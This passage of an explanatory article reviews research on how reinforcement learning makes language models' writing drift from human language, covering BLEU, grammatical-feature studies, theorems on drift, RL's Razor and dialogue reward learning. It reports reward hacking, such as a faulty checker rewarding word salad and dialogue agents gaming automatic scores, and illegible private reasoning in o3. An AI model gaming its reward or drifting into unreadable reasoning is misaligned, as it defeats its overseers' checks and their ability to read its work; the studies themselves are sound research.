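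BLEU, which counts the word sequences a text shares with a reference text, works better for translation than for conversation because in translation the intended meaning of each sentence is known. In the chain of translators, unrestricted RL raised BLEU for the German from 16.30 to 24.51 but lowered it for the intermediate English from 27.18 to 12.38, a large enough fall to be strong evidence of drift.

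Length also affects BLEU, which measures the share of generated words and phrases that appear in the reference. If a message reproduces an eight-word reference exactly and then adds eight words of padding, the share of matching words falls by about half. The English messages grew very long during RL because nothing in the reward encouraged the first model to stop, so Lee and colleagues limited each message to the length of the French sentence.

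BLEU also doesn't distinguish a change in meaning from a harmless change in wording. If the correct reply is "I've booked you a guesthouse for three nights", replacing "guesthouse" with "museum" lowers the score as much as replacing it with "room", though only "museum" makes the sentence absurd.

### Ratings and readers

People can rate fluency directly, but their ratings depend on what they see. A rater has no reason to mark down "The Alder is a pleasant hotel", even if a user simulator takes it to mean something else. Verbal tics are also hard to judge from one example. Reinhart and colleagues found "tapestry" in 23% of the texts GPT-4o wrote, but a rater who sees the word once may find it only a little flowery. The type of text also matters, since such words stand out more in a newspaper report than in fiction.

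A more practical test is whether readers can use the text. Lazaridou and colleagues had people pick a picture from the model's description, and Sullivan and Koller had other language models guess an answer from part of the reasoning that led to it. Machine readers cost less than human ones, but they may follow text that people cannot, and their own language may have drifted. Readers may also guess correctly from a few key words without understanding the text.

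Real users show that they are having trouble when they ask again. Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026), in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, studied more than 84,000 conversations about money or health that people in the United States had held with ChatGPT and Gemini between July and October 2025. They looked for two signs of difficulty:

- **Repeated prompts:** the user largely repeats or rewords an earlier request, which the researchers detected from the words the two messages share.
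- **Clarification:** the user says that the assistant's answer was confusing or asks what it meant, which a trained classifier detected.

They then related these events to the replies that came before them, allowing for the topic and the user's goal. The Flesch reading-ease score, a standard measure based on word and sentence length, was not significantly related to repeated prompts. In both subjects, replies that scored as easier to read went with slightly more requests for clarification. Longer replies and more varied vocabulary went with slightly fewer repeated prompts, though the advantage of varied vocabulary shrank as replies grew longer. According to the model Wang, Bilal and Zaman fitted, that advantage disappears at about 600 words in conversations about money.

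In the same financial conversations, longer text was associated with fewer requests for clarification when it had few content words (nouns, verbs and adjectives) relative to function words, and with more requests when it had many. The odds of a request were also about 2.6 times as high when the user was trying to learn about finance as when they were not, and were lower for simple look-ups.

These results undermine attempts to measure difficulty with a single formula, but they are weak evidence about cause because the study did not randomly assign users to long or short replies. The two signs are also imperfect, since people repeat a request when an answer is clear but wrong, and someone who misunderstands a reply without realising it will not ask for clarification. The study also did not compare models before and after RL, so it does not explain how replies came to be hard to understand.

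### Counting grammatical features

Linguists can also compare how often people and models use particular constructions. To do this, Reinhart and colleagues took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each of 12,000 human texts in six genres, including academic writing, fiction, blogs and speech. They gave the first passage to GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and four versions of Llama 3, asked each model to write 500 more words in the same style, and compared the results with the second human passage. After they removed refusals and unusably short answers, 8,290 texts had a continuation from every model.

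They measured each passage on 66 features devised by the linguist Douglas Biber, such as average word length, hedging phrases and the passive voice. A classifier using only these features picked the correct one of the seven sources for 66% of passages, compared with 14% for random guessing. Most of its errors came from confusing a larger and a smaller version of the same model. It mistook only 4.2% of the models' texts for human ones and 9.8% of the human texts for a model's.

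GPT-4o used present participial clauses 5.3 times as often as the human authors. For example, it wrote that a man danced around a ring, "leaning on his agility" and "evading" heavy blows. It used nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") 2.1 times as often. Both constructions are ordinary English and only their frequency is unusual, so checking single sentences for errors would not reveal the difference.

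A single feature can be misleading. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) compared two versions of Llama 3.1 8B and found four long dashes in about 8,000 words from the pretrained version and none from the instruction-tuned version, although people often associate long dashes with AI writing. *Not X, but When* (2026) counted a Mandarin construction similar to "not X, but Y". It appeared 0.942 times per 10,000 characters in human text and 2.38 to 8.68 times in text from commercial models. Ten of the twelve openly available models used it fewer than 0.5 times, which also differs from human usage. Even a model that matched the human rate could use the construction in the wrong places.

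Reinhart and colleagues' classifiers, which use many features, were much less accurate on abstracts of scientific papers, some of which GPT-3.5 had written. Those trained on text from pretrained Llama models did no better than chance. The features that separate human from machine text in one genre may therefore not do so in another.

### Why base and tuned models differ

For Llama 3, Reinhart and colleagues could compare base models, which have had only pretraining, with instruction-tuned versions, which have had further training to answer questions and carry out tasks. The base models used most features at close to human rates, while the tuned models departed much further from them. Model size made little difference. The words that each model most overused show a similar contrast:

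| Model | Most overused word | Rate compared with human authors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | Deborah | 52 times |
| Llama 3 8B, tuned | unease | 101 times |
| Llama 3 70B, base | bananas | 31 times |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | unease | 63 times |
| GPT-4o | camaraderie | 162 times |

The base models' words seem to appear by chance in particular documents, and the figure for "Deborah" comes mostly from the document that repeated it 308 times. The tuned models, like GPT-4o, often use "palpable" and "camaraderie". *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) likewise found that a base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to human text overall.

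Instruction tuning normally includes both supervised fine-tuning and some form of training on people's preferences, so RL may not be what made the models less human. Reinhart and colleagues note that the companies had not documented the process publicly. Fine-tuning alone could change a model's style if the example replies came from another model, whose habits it can pick up by imitation, without any reward. For Olmo 3, an openly documented family of models, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 among the sources of the roughly 2.2 million fine-tuning examples.

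The tuned models also respond differently to the test's instruction. Llama's tuned versions overused the word "continuation" because they sometimes began with "Here is the continuation of the text", so this overuse is not a general change in how they write.

Comparing stages of training can narrow down the cause. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) measured how far the replies of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, another open model family, differed in meaning. The distance was 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.172 after direct preference optimisation (which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies without sampling new ones), and 0.164 after RL with verifiable rewards (which come from an automatic check, such as whether an answer is correct). Most of this convergence came before RL. However, the two families grew further apart in their use of headings and of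 stock openings and closings up to the end of RL. These figures compare models with each other, so they do not show which stage moved either family furthest from human writing.

To isolate the effect of RL, researchers need to start from one model, change only the reward training, and test the results with the same prompts and sampling method. Olmo 3 makes this comparison possible because its released versions include some that went straight from pretraining to RL. Lee and colleagues came close to this design by measuring the same English-writing model before and after it learned from the reward. Their models are small and old, but the fall in BLEU is more direct evidence about RL than the gap between base and tuned Llama.

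## Why maximising reward moves a model away from human language

In Lee and colleagues' chain of translators, "punk" earned as much as "child" if it led to the same German word, and in the unrestricted runs nothing else favoured ordinary English. The general argument that RL moves a model away from human language has the same three premises:

1. The reward does not depend on the form of the language.
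2. Many unnatural forms earn as much reward as natural ones, or more.
3. Nothing else in training holds the model's language in place.

Many task rewards don't depend on wording. Inform and Success, for instance, are unaffected by the words around the hotel's name and phone number. A reward learned from people's preferences does depend on wording, because people read the wording when they compared the replies.

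The second premise covers two cases. If a garbled reply and a clear one earn the same reward, the reward doesn't push the model towards either. If the garbled reply earns more, training reinforces it whenever the model produces it.

The third premise fails if training penalises the model for diverging from a reference model, or if the model continues to imitate human text. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 may show what happens without these restraints. Its private reasoning contained phrases like "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". A contributor to *The unintelligibility is ours*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, doubts that o3 learned to write this way because it was more efficient than English, since an efficient code would be unlikely to repeat a word. The contributor suggests that o3's writing drifted gradually because nothing rewarded it for keeping a humanlike style, but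 they did not observe the training and are guessing from the finished text.

### How a rare reply can win

Suppose the assistant has three possible replies to a user who wants a cheap room. Reply A offers a room and reply B books it. Reply C is a jumble of hotel names, phone numbers and the word "booked", to which a faulty checker gives full marks. The model holds a score $\theta_a$ for each reply and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

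$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{\theta_a}}{\sum_b e^{\theta_b}}$$

If $\bar r$ is the average reward, the exact policy gradient pushes each score by an amount proportional to

$$\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial \theta_a} = \pi(a)\,\big(r(a) - \bar r\big)$$

a formula that Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, use to study how fast such training converges. Here the average reward is 0.620, which gives these pushes:

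| Reply | Probability | Reward | Reward minus average | Push on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: offers a room | 0.600 | 0.5 | −0.120 | −0.072 |
| B: books the room | 0.399 | 0.8 | +0.180 | +0.072 |
| C: word salad | 0.001 | 1.0 | +0.380 | +0.0004 |

C has the highest reward, but the push on it is almost 200 times weaker than the push on B, because training reinforces a reply only as often as the policy produces it. So RL improves the assistant at first. With a step size of 1, B's probability rises from 40% to 90% in about 25 steps and to 99% in about 180. C becomes rarer over the same period because B's score grows much faster than C's.

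As B approaches certainty, the average reward approaches 0.8 and the push on B fades. C still earns 0.2 more than the average. For three replies, Mei and colleagues derive the point after which the best-rewarded one can only gain. In this example, C's probability must be at least

$$\frac{r_B - r_A}{2\,(r_C - r_B)} = \frac{0.3}{0.4} = 0.75$$

times A's. By the time C gets there, its probability has fallen to about 1 in 50,000. It then grows, very slowly at first, and overtakes B after roughly 300,000 steps.

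Mei and colleagues prove that under exact policy-gradient training, the probability of the best-rewarded action eventually approaches 1, however rare that action is at the start. But their upper bound on the time needed to get a good result grows with the inverse square of the lowest probability the action has during training, so the guarantee can be of little practical use.

Real training can reinforce a rare reply less or more than the example suggests. It learns from sampled replies, and a run could easily finish without sampling one that occurs once in 50,000. But GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, which can strongly reinforce a reply that has only a tiny advantage. In a group of seven Bs and one C, C beats the average by only 0.175, but the division raises this to 2.65. There are also countless versions of word salad, and because a language model uses the same parameters for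 all its replies, reinforcing one version can make others more likely.

The outcome also depends on C having a strictly higher reward than B. When two replies have the same reward $r$, the difference between the pushes on them is $(\pi_1 - \pi_2)(r - \bar r)$. If that reward is above average, the more common reply's lead grows. A reward that did not depend on form would therefore favour the forms the model already uses most, which after pretraining are mostly human ones.

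### Credit for incidental words

That calculation treats each reply as a unit with its own score. In a language model, all the tokens of a reply share its reward, so training also reinforces words that contributed nothing.

Suppose the assistant tries the Cambridge booking four times, succeeds twice, and uses the word "splendid" in two of the four attempts. There is a one in six chance that those two attempts are the successful ones, in which case training makes "splendid" more probable even though it didn't help with the booking. It is equally likely that both are failures, which makes the word less probable. These effects cancel over many runs, but in a single run the word's frequency can drift, and nothing returns it to its original level. The random changes shrink once nearly all or nearly none of the replies contain the word, because successes and failures then hardly differ in how often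 they use it, so a habit that forms by accident can last.

The updates to other incidental words do not cancel even on average, because those words tend to occur alongside something useful. If the replies that book a room also open with "Great choice!", training reinforces the opening along with the booking.

In *Beyond Uniform Credit*, Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026) measured how unevenly the parts of a text contribute to success. They divided 1,467 model-written solutions to grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K collection into 13,737 short spans, then blanked out one span at a time and recorded how the probability of the final answer changed. By their threshold, 10.9% of the spans were critical, and chains of calculations were 11 times as common among these as among the least important spans. Another 3.5% were distractors, whose removal made the answer more probable. Ordinary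 GRPO reinforces the distractors in a correct solution as strongly as the calculations.

When Khandoga and colleagues gave more weight to the important spans, accuracy rose by 0.8 to 1.1 percentage points across three models, so uniform credit lowers accuracy only slightly. This does not show that the language stays natural, because the reward does not remove words that do not lower it. The study did not track whether such words became more common during training.

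### Three theorems about drift

Sullivan and Koller turn the informal argument into theorems about models that reason before they answer. Such a model reads a problem, writes out some reasoning and then gives an answer. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other, so it does not depend on the reasoning at all. Drift is again the KL divergence with human language first. In plain words, the theorems are:

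1. RL permits unlimited drift. For any amount of drift, there is a sequence of models that starts from the given one and exceeds that amount without the expected reward ever falling.
2. Supervised fine-tuning on a fixed set of complete solutions keeps drift below some finite bound.
3. Any limit on drift also limits reward, because a looser limit always allows a higher expected reward.

To prove the first theorem, Sullivan and Koller imagine a model that always writes the least human-like reasoning possible and then gives the best answer. They mix this model into the starting one in ever larger proportions. The reward never falls below its starting value, while the drift grows without bound. The proof counts any sequence of models with non-decreasing reward as a training run, so no learning method has to arrive at these mixtures. The theorem therefore shows that the reward does not prevent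 drift, and Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that it does not establish RL as the cause.

The second theorem holds because fine-tuning is not allowed to increase the mismatch between the model and its example solutions, which are a fixed distance from human language. Its result differs from the first theorem's more because of what the training objective covers than because one method is RL and the other is imitation. Fine-tuning on the answers alone would leave the reasoning as unconstrained as RL does. The bound can be enormous, because it grows with the largest ratio, over all possible texts, between a text's probability in human language and its probability in the fine-tuning data.

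The third theorem is the most worrying because it seems to make clear language and high performance incompatible. In the proof, the best possible policy always gives the right answer. People at least occasionally give other answers, so the best policy's drift from human language is infinite by this definition. Any policy with finite drift gets less reward, and could get more by becoming slightly more like the best one.

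Changes in the answers alone can satisfy the theorem. Suppose people reason about a problem and slip at the last step 10% of the time. A model that reasons exactly as they do but slips 0.1% of the time has a drift of 0.37. If its reasoning stays the same and it slips once in a million times, the drift is 1.06, and it keeps rising as errors become rarer.

Sullivan and Koller reply that a change in the answers still counts as drift. On a problem that people usually get wrong, a model that kept human reasoning but gave correct answers would often follow faulty working with the right result, so the working could no longer mean what it used to. This reasonably describes such a model, but another model might always write as the few successful people do. A person could have written each of its solutions, yet its drift would still be infinite because it would never produce the failed attempts. The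 measure also penalises lost variety, so a hotel assistant that never says "Sorry, I can't find anything" would count as having drifted from clerks who sometimes do.

The third theorem therefore does not prove that making text readable lowers performance. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that it does not show how much drift a practical level of reward requires, and they have not tested it experimentally. They do cite the developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, who found that discouraging the model from mixing languages made its reasoning more readable but lowered its performance.

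### Experiments on three small models

Sullivan and Koller compared RL with supervised fine-tuning on GSM8K, using base versions of Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B. They trained each model with a variant of GRPO and, separately, by fine-tuning on written solutions. They used five random seeds for each model and method, making 30 runs in all.

As a stand-in for drift, they measured legibility. They cut each solution off at ten points, from the very beginning to 90% of the way through, and showed the fragment to three small instruction-tuned models without the original problem. The readers had to guess which answer the writer would give, whether or not it was correct. Since fine-tuning and RL led to different levels of accuracy, the researchers also compared versions of the models that performed about equally well. The last two columns give the legibility of the RL text minus that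 of the fine-tuned text, added up over the cut-off points, so a negative number means that the RL text was harder to follow:

| Model | Accuracy before training | After RL | After fine-tuning | Legibility gap, best versions | Legibility gap, similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 2% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma | 1% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen | 20% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.01 |

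By this measure, Llama and Gemma drifted during RL and Qwen did not. Sullivan and Koller attribute the difference to how new the task was to each model. Before RL, the models often solved a problem and then kept writing more problems of their own, and the official score counted only the last answer. In 41% of cases, Qwen was marked wrong although its first answer was correct, so about two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop. This happened in only 6% of cases for Llama and 2% for Gemma, so they had to learn behaviour they had rarely shown before. Sullivan and Koller hypothesise that new ways of writing arise as a side effect when models learn new ways of solving problems through RL. They think Gemma drifted less than Llama because its low success rate gave it little to learn from.

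The drift was mild. After RL, many of Llama's sentences were stiff and repetitive, and some were confused, but they were not gibberish. In one problem, a man adopts a dog and takes it to a groomer who charges $100, less a 30% discount. Llama wrote that "the total cost of the dog is $100" but still got the right price for the grooming. In another solution, it wrote "2 - 25 = 23".

Three models are too few to show what role novelty plays. The task was familiar to only one, which also differs from the others in many other ways. The fine-tuned models had also learned to imitate GSM8K's solutions, whose format may have appeared in the readers' training data, so the RL text could have been less familiar to the readers without being less clear. Format can't be the whole explanation, though, because the same readers showed almost no gap for Qwen.

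A further test used other runs of the same model, trained by the same method, as readers. For Llama and Gemma, the RL runs followed one another's text less well than the fine-tuned runs did, and Sullivan and Koller infer that each RL run had developed its own way of writing. This would be expected if chance during sampling decides which incidental words survive. But text with few clues to its answer is hard for every reader, so the same result could occur even if the runs did not each have their own way of writing.

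### RL's Razor

In other experiments, RL changed a model less than fine-tuning did. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions and using software tools. The reward depended only on success or failure, and there was no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared RL with fine-tuning at the same accuracy on the new task. The RL models stayed closer to the starting model and kept nearly all of their performance on unrelated tests, while the fine-tuned models lost much more. Shenfeld and colleagues call this RL's Razor: of the many ways to solve a new task, RL tends to find those closest to the original model.

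To find the cause, they compared four training methods on the science questions. Two methods learned from answers the model was currently producing, and two learned from answers collected elsewhere. The first two stayed much closer to the starting model, even though one of them just imitated the model's correct answers and ignored its mistakes. So RL stays close to the starting model because it trains on the model's own output, which the model already had some tendency to write.

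The booking example shows how this works if the checker can only pass or fail a reply. Suppose B and C both pass and A fails. If the assistant keeps only its passing replies, it will give B 99.75% of the time and C 0.25%. B remains 399 times as common as C, as it was before training. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all policies that always pass, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the starting model, with the new policy first. They also prove that policy-gradient training converges to the closest successful policy that the model can represent. The proof requires conditions that, as they acknowledge, neural networks do not generally satisfy. (The plain gradient used earlier would make C rarer still, because it favours the more common of two equally rewarded replies.)

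Some of the apparent conflict with Sullivan and Koller comes from the direction in which the divergence is measured. With the new policy first, the assistant that always passes has a divergence of 0.92 from its starting point, the smallest that any such assistant can have. Sullivan and Koller's definition puts the human distribution first. If the starting model takes that place, the divergence is infinite, because the assistant never gives reply A any more. The direction does not explain the experiments, however, because Shenfeld and colleagues also put the starting model first when they measured how far their trained models had moved, and RL still moved less.

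Sullivan and Koller reconcile the findings by considering how new the task is to the base model. If the model can already solve a problem, the closest solution is to do so more often, which hardly changes its language. No close solution exists for a problem it can't solve. In the booking example, suppose a proper booking is so difficult that B starts with a probability of 0.0001, while C still has 0.001. Of the replies that pass, 91% are now word salad. The policy closest to the starting model would then produce word salad most of the time, even though C earns no more than B.

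Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, confirmed that RL causes less forgetting than fine-tuning in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. Removing the KL penalty made little difference except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. They also simulated learning with bell curves to explain why RL might preserve old knowledge. When a single curve represented everything the model knew, RL moved it towards the new task and lost slightly more of the old knowledge than fine-tuning did. When old and new behaviour had separate curves, RL moved the new one and left the old one almost intact. Real language models probably resemble the second case, since they can behave differently in different contexts.

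Neither study was about style. The tests of earlier abilities were mostly tasks such as multiple-choice questions, maths and programming, and a model could keep its scores on these while its sentences became stranger. The measured divergences reflect wording, but only on the new task.

A model can also lose abilities over a long RL run. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, studied RL without a KL penalty on a fixed set of problems. If every attempt at a problem succeeds, each reward equals the group average and the problem contributes nothing to the update. An assistant that has mastered simple bookings therefore stops learning from them, while updates from harder bookings keep changing it.

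To isolate this effect, Shen and colleagues saved the successful solutions from RL runs and used them to fine-tune fresh copies of the starting models. They trained some copies on the solutions in the order RL had produced them, and others on the same solutions in shuffled order. On programming problems, a Llama model trained in the original order ended up an average of 12.4 percentage points below the best success rate it had reached on each problem. With the shuffled order, the drop was 4.3 points. The solutions were identical, so the difference must come from the order in which RL had produced them. RL may take the shortest route to solving a new task, but the model does not reliably keep the abilities it gains during training.

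### From private reasoning to replies

Most of this evidence comes from reasoning that users do not normally read, and some of the best-known examples are weaker than they first appeared. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2025 paper by Jose, which found that leading reasoning models sometimes wrote illegible passages and gave worse answers when these were removed. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the model's written reasoning), the blogger nostalgebraist repeated part of the work, giving DeepSeek-R1 the same science questions on a different company's servers. The average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3, none of the reasoning was gibberish, and the model answered more questions correctly. Much of the original gibberish probably came from a faulty installation of the model rather than its training. Jose found the re-run convincing and conceded that the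 paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. Sullivan and Koller also reproduce a nonsensical passage that the evaluation group METR found in GPT-5's reasoning, so the evidence for illegible reasoning does not depend on Jose's paper alone.

A hotel assistant's reply differs from private reasoning because the user has to act on it. If the user cannot understand the question about parking, the booking fails, so even a reward for the booking alone depends on being understood. This pressure keeps language understandable only where the user needs it, and only if the user is human, since a user simulator may learn to follow language that people cannot. Greetings, compliments and closing remarks can still change freely because they do not affect the booking, just as private reasoning can when a checker reads only the answer.

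Many assistants also learn from rewards that depend on wording, which makes the first premise false. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one such reward, designed to give ChatGPT an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the reward gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same problem. The model began using these words more often in its Nerdy replies, but their use also rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy instructions, where this reward had never applied. OpenAI suspects that the habit spread further when developers used the model's own outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning. A habit of wording can therefore spread beyond the setting where it was rewarded. Habits from private reasoning might spread in the same way to the replies that users read, but Sullivan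 and Koller's experiments did not test this.

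## What the reward pays for and the style that results

OpenAI designed its "Nerdy" reward to change how ChatGPT writes, but rewards designed for other purposes can change style too. The resulting style depends on whether the reward measures task success, correct answers, people's preferences or naturalness.

### Success at the task

Inform and Success do not show which replies deserve credit, and imitation weights every recorded reply equally. Goodbyes occur in almost every conversation, so under imitation they can take up more of the training than the replies that make bookings.

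Ramachandran, Hashimoto and Xiong (2021), in *Causal-aware Safe Policy Improvement for Task-oriented dialogue*, tackled both problems. Their method, CASPI, learns a reward for each turn from the scores of whole conversations:

1. Ten copies of a small dialogue model learn to imitate different portions of MultiWOZ.
2. After each pass through the data, every copy writes replies for conversations outside its own portion. The replies are poor at first and improve with training, which produces conversations of varying quality.
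3. A formula scores each conversation by adding Inform, Success and a weighted BLEU.
4. A reward network gives every turn a number between 0 and 1, and training adjusts these numbers until their totals agree with the scores.
5. The final dialogue model imitates the human clerks, with weights that come from the learned rewards.

The fourth step compares two conversations at a time. If $R(\tau)$ is the total of the learned rewards in conversation $\tau$ and $M(\tau)$ is its score, training aims for

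$$\frac{R(\tau_1)}{R(\tau_1)+R(\tau_2)} = \frac{M(\tau_1)}{M(\tau_1)+M(\tau_2)}$$

A conversation that scores three times as high as another should have three times the total reward. We can't tell from one pair which turn raised the score. But if conversations with a booking reference consistently score higher, the network can fit all the pairs only by assigning more reward to the turn with the reference.

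In one train-booking dialogue, the question about the day of travel received a reward of 0.0614 and the offer of a particular train received 0.1298. The turn that made the booking and gave the reference number received 0.2295, about nine times the goodbye's 0.0249.

Ramachandran and colleagues applied CASPI to MinTL, a dialogue system built on a pretrained language model. Inform rose from 84.88 to 94.59 and Success from 74.91 to 85.59, while BLEU hardly changed. These were medians of five runs. When Feng and colleagues ran the same code and took the mean, they got 91.37 for Inform and 82.80 for Success, which are smaller but still large gains.

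BLEU probably held steady because the model was still learning its wording from human clerks. The reward changed how much each of their replies counted in training, but it did not reinforce sentences the model had generated itself.

Even so, Ramachandran and colleagues noticed two problems, especially in models trained on little data. An agent they call greedy makes bookings too soon. In one example, it booked a taxi before the user had given a destination or a time. A cautious agent writes long replies with more information than the user needs, to avoid losing reward by leaving something out, much like the imagined hotel assistant that recites every phone number and postcode. The researchers attribute both problems to gaps in the automatic scores.

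A version of CASPI trained on 5% of the data had good automatic scores, but raters found its replies less appropriate than those of an older system trained on all the data. To address this, the researchers had a person compare pairs of the model's replies in 40 conversations and added these comparisons to the reward learning. Ratings for appropriateness and fluency both rose, though the test used only three raters and 24 conversations.

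Feng and colleagues learned the rewards from several conversations at once instead of two. One of their methods, RewardNet, extends CASPI's comparison to three or more conversations. The other, RewardMLE, ignores the size of the scores and uses only their order, which makes it less sensitive to errors in them. With the conversations numbered from best to worst, it maximises the probability

$$P = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \frac{e^{R(\tau_i)}}{\sum_{k=i}^{N} e^{R(\tau_k)}}$$

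The first factor is the chance of picking the best conversation from all of them, the second is the chance of picking the next best from the rest, and so on. Three conversations with learned totals of 2, 1 and 0 give a probability of about 0.49, and training would raise that probability by widening the gaps between the totals.

| Method | Inform | Success | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| MinTL, imitation only | 84.88 | 74.91 | 17.89 |
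| CASPI, as re-run by Feng and colleagues | 91.37 | 82.80 | 17.70 |
| RewardNet, three conversations at a time | 92.77 | 84.28 | 17.74 |
| RewardMLE, five conversations at a time | 91.49 | 83.38 | 18.97 |
| RewardNet plus a policy gradient | 92.63 | 84.32 | 18.35 |

Most of the improvement comes from rewarding each turn, and the better ranking methods add a point or two. Only the system in the last row also learned from its own replies. It gave them a small weight and kept imitating the clerks, and its BLEU did not fall. Ten people rated replies at 50 points in the test conversations and, on average, found those from Feng and colleagues' model more appropriate and more fluent than CASPI's. So a reward for task success need not make language worse, at least while human replies supply most of the wording.

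Adding BLEU to the reward would seem an obvious way to protect the wording. Prajapat and Toshniwal (2024), in *Improving Multi-Domain Task-Oriented Dialogue System with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with a small version of GPT-2, using the reward

$$\text{Reward} = \alpha \times \text{Success} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{BLEU} + 1$$

They combined this with ordinary imitation and got their best results with $\alpha = 0.8$. Compared with UBAR, a similar system trained by imitation alone, Success rose from 82.0 to 84.6 and Inform from 93.7 to 95.2. BLEU fell from 17.64 to 16.80, although the reward included it. It fell in both short and long conversations, by 0.59 to 1.28 points.

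Giving BLEU a larger share of the reward did not solve the problem. All seven combinations of settings that Prajapat and Toshniwal tried had a lower BLEU than UBAR. With the other setting held fixed, BLEU was 17.00 when it made up 30% of the weighted sum and 17.24 when it made up 10%.

The training design may explain this. Every reply has a positive reward because of the added 1, and the method subtracts no baseline. Training therefore makes whatever the model writes more probable, including poor replies, though it raises the probability of good ones more. The researchers also kept the version of the model with the highest Success on their validation data, which may not have been the one with the best BLEU.

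The drop may also come partly from extra detail. When a user asked for a train to King's Cross, UBAR gave the train's number and times, while the RL model also named both stations. The human clerk named them too, but a model that habitually adds details will often use words that are not in the single reference reply. The drop is small in any case, at less than one point.

### Correct answers in few words

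A second pressure arises when training rewards correct answers and penalizes every token. Clark and colleagues suspect that this combination makes text from recent models dense, and they first checked whether the text is in fact dense.

The study used text from 14 models. Nine were at or near the frontier: four versions of Claude, three of GPT-5.6, and the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The other five were small open models, two from the Llama 3.1 family and three from Olmo 3. All the models except the two base versions held casual conversations on ten topics with a simulated user. The nine large models also looked for bugs in five software projects, and all 14 wrote persuasive essays for school assignments.

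In these texts, Clark and colleagues counted features that earlier research had linked to difficulty in reading. Readers spend longer on words they could not predict, for example, and have to remember more when related words are far apart. The examples here are invented:

| Feature | Example | Plainer version |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word sequences | "a parking-positive hotel" | "a hotel with parking" |
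| Related words far apart | "The hotel that you and your brother liked last week has closed." | "You and your brother liked a hotel last week. It has closed." |
| Object relative clause without "that" | "the room you booked" | "the room that you booked" |
| Three or more nouns in a row | "hotel booking confirmation email" | "the email that confirms your booking" |
| Noun turned into a verb | "Postcode me." | "Send me your postcode." |
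| Lifeless subject with a verb for living things | "Your dates are fighting your budget." | "Rooms on those dates cost more than your budget." |

Some of these are ordinary English, and none is hard to understand by itself. The difficulty comes when a text uses many of them.

All nine large models used more rare word sequences and more inanimate subjects than people did. In conversation, most of them also used longer strings of nouns, put related words farther apart, and used more relative clauses without "that". The human texts were film subtitles for chat, posts from a question-and-answer site for coding, and highly rated essays by American school students. Subtitles and school essays are fairly simple, so the gap might be smaller if the models were compared with adult prose.

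Topic could also explain some of the difference, since a model may need unusual words to discuss an unusual subject. To control for this, the researchers machine-translated every sentence into Japanese and back. The round trip keeps roughly the same meaning but tends to replace odd wording with common wording. If a feature becomes rarer after translation, the model could have expressed the same content in a more ordinary way.

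In chat, coding and essays, the round trip made the word sequences of nearly all the large models more common. It also generally led to fewer nouns used as verbs, fewer inanimate subjects, fewer relative clauses without "that" and more clauses with "that". Noun stacks and the distances between related words shrank in chat and coding, but mostly not in essays.

Machine translation would presumably remove some unusual wording from anyone's writing, so the reduction alone does not prove that a model writes strangely, and the differences between models are better evidence. Rare word sequences changed little or not at all for the Llama models and the base version of Olmo. The effect was larger for the instruction-tuned Olmo and larger still for the Olmo trained to reason, which matched the frontier models. This order fits the idea that training for correct answers makes text denser, although the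 three Olmo versions differ in other ways too.

A newer model can write less densely than its predecessor. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons across the features and types of text, and in eight of these the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. The sample was only ten conversations and five coding sessions per model, but such a consistent difference is unlikely to be chance. Clark and colleagues tested finished models, so they could not determine which change in training made the prose easier. But the result shows that a developer can make a model's writing less dense without returning to a weaker model.

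#### A penalty for length

Clark and colleagues then tested whether pressure for brevity can cause this kind of change. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to turn notes about an event into one English sentence. The reward for a sentence $y$ was

$$R = c \times f - \lambda\,|y|$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the sentence expresses the event correctly and 0 otherwise, $f$ is 1 if its format is right and 0 otherwise, and $|y|$ is its length in tokens. The penalty per token, $\lambda$, was 0, 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1. With $\lambda = 0.01$, a correct sentence of ten tokens gets a reward of 0.90 and one of eleven gets 0.89.

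The model could express most of the events in two ways that differed by one token, such as "knew the answer was wrong" and "knew that the answer was wrong". People use both, and are more likely to include "that" when the words after it are hard to predict. The researchers trained the model with GRPO three times for each penalty, both with and without a KL penalty for departing from the original model.

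When neither penalty applied, the preference for the shorter version ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the random seed. Both versions earned the same reward, so this directly shows drift by chance.

Without the KL penalty, even the smallest length penalty per token removed this randomness. In every run, the model came to use the shorter form almost always, and it left out "that" in more than 98% of its correct sentences in both constructions where it had practised doing so. A length penalty of 0.01 can have such a large effect because, once all the attempts in a GRPO group are correct, their rewards differ only by length. This happened even though Clark and colleagues omitted GRPO's usual division by the spread of the rewards, which would have magnified that difference.

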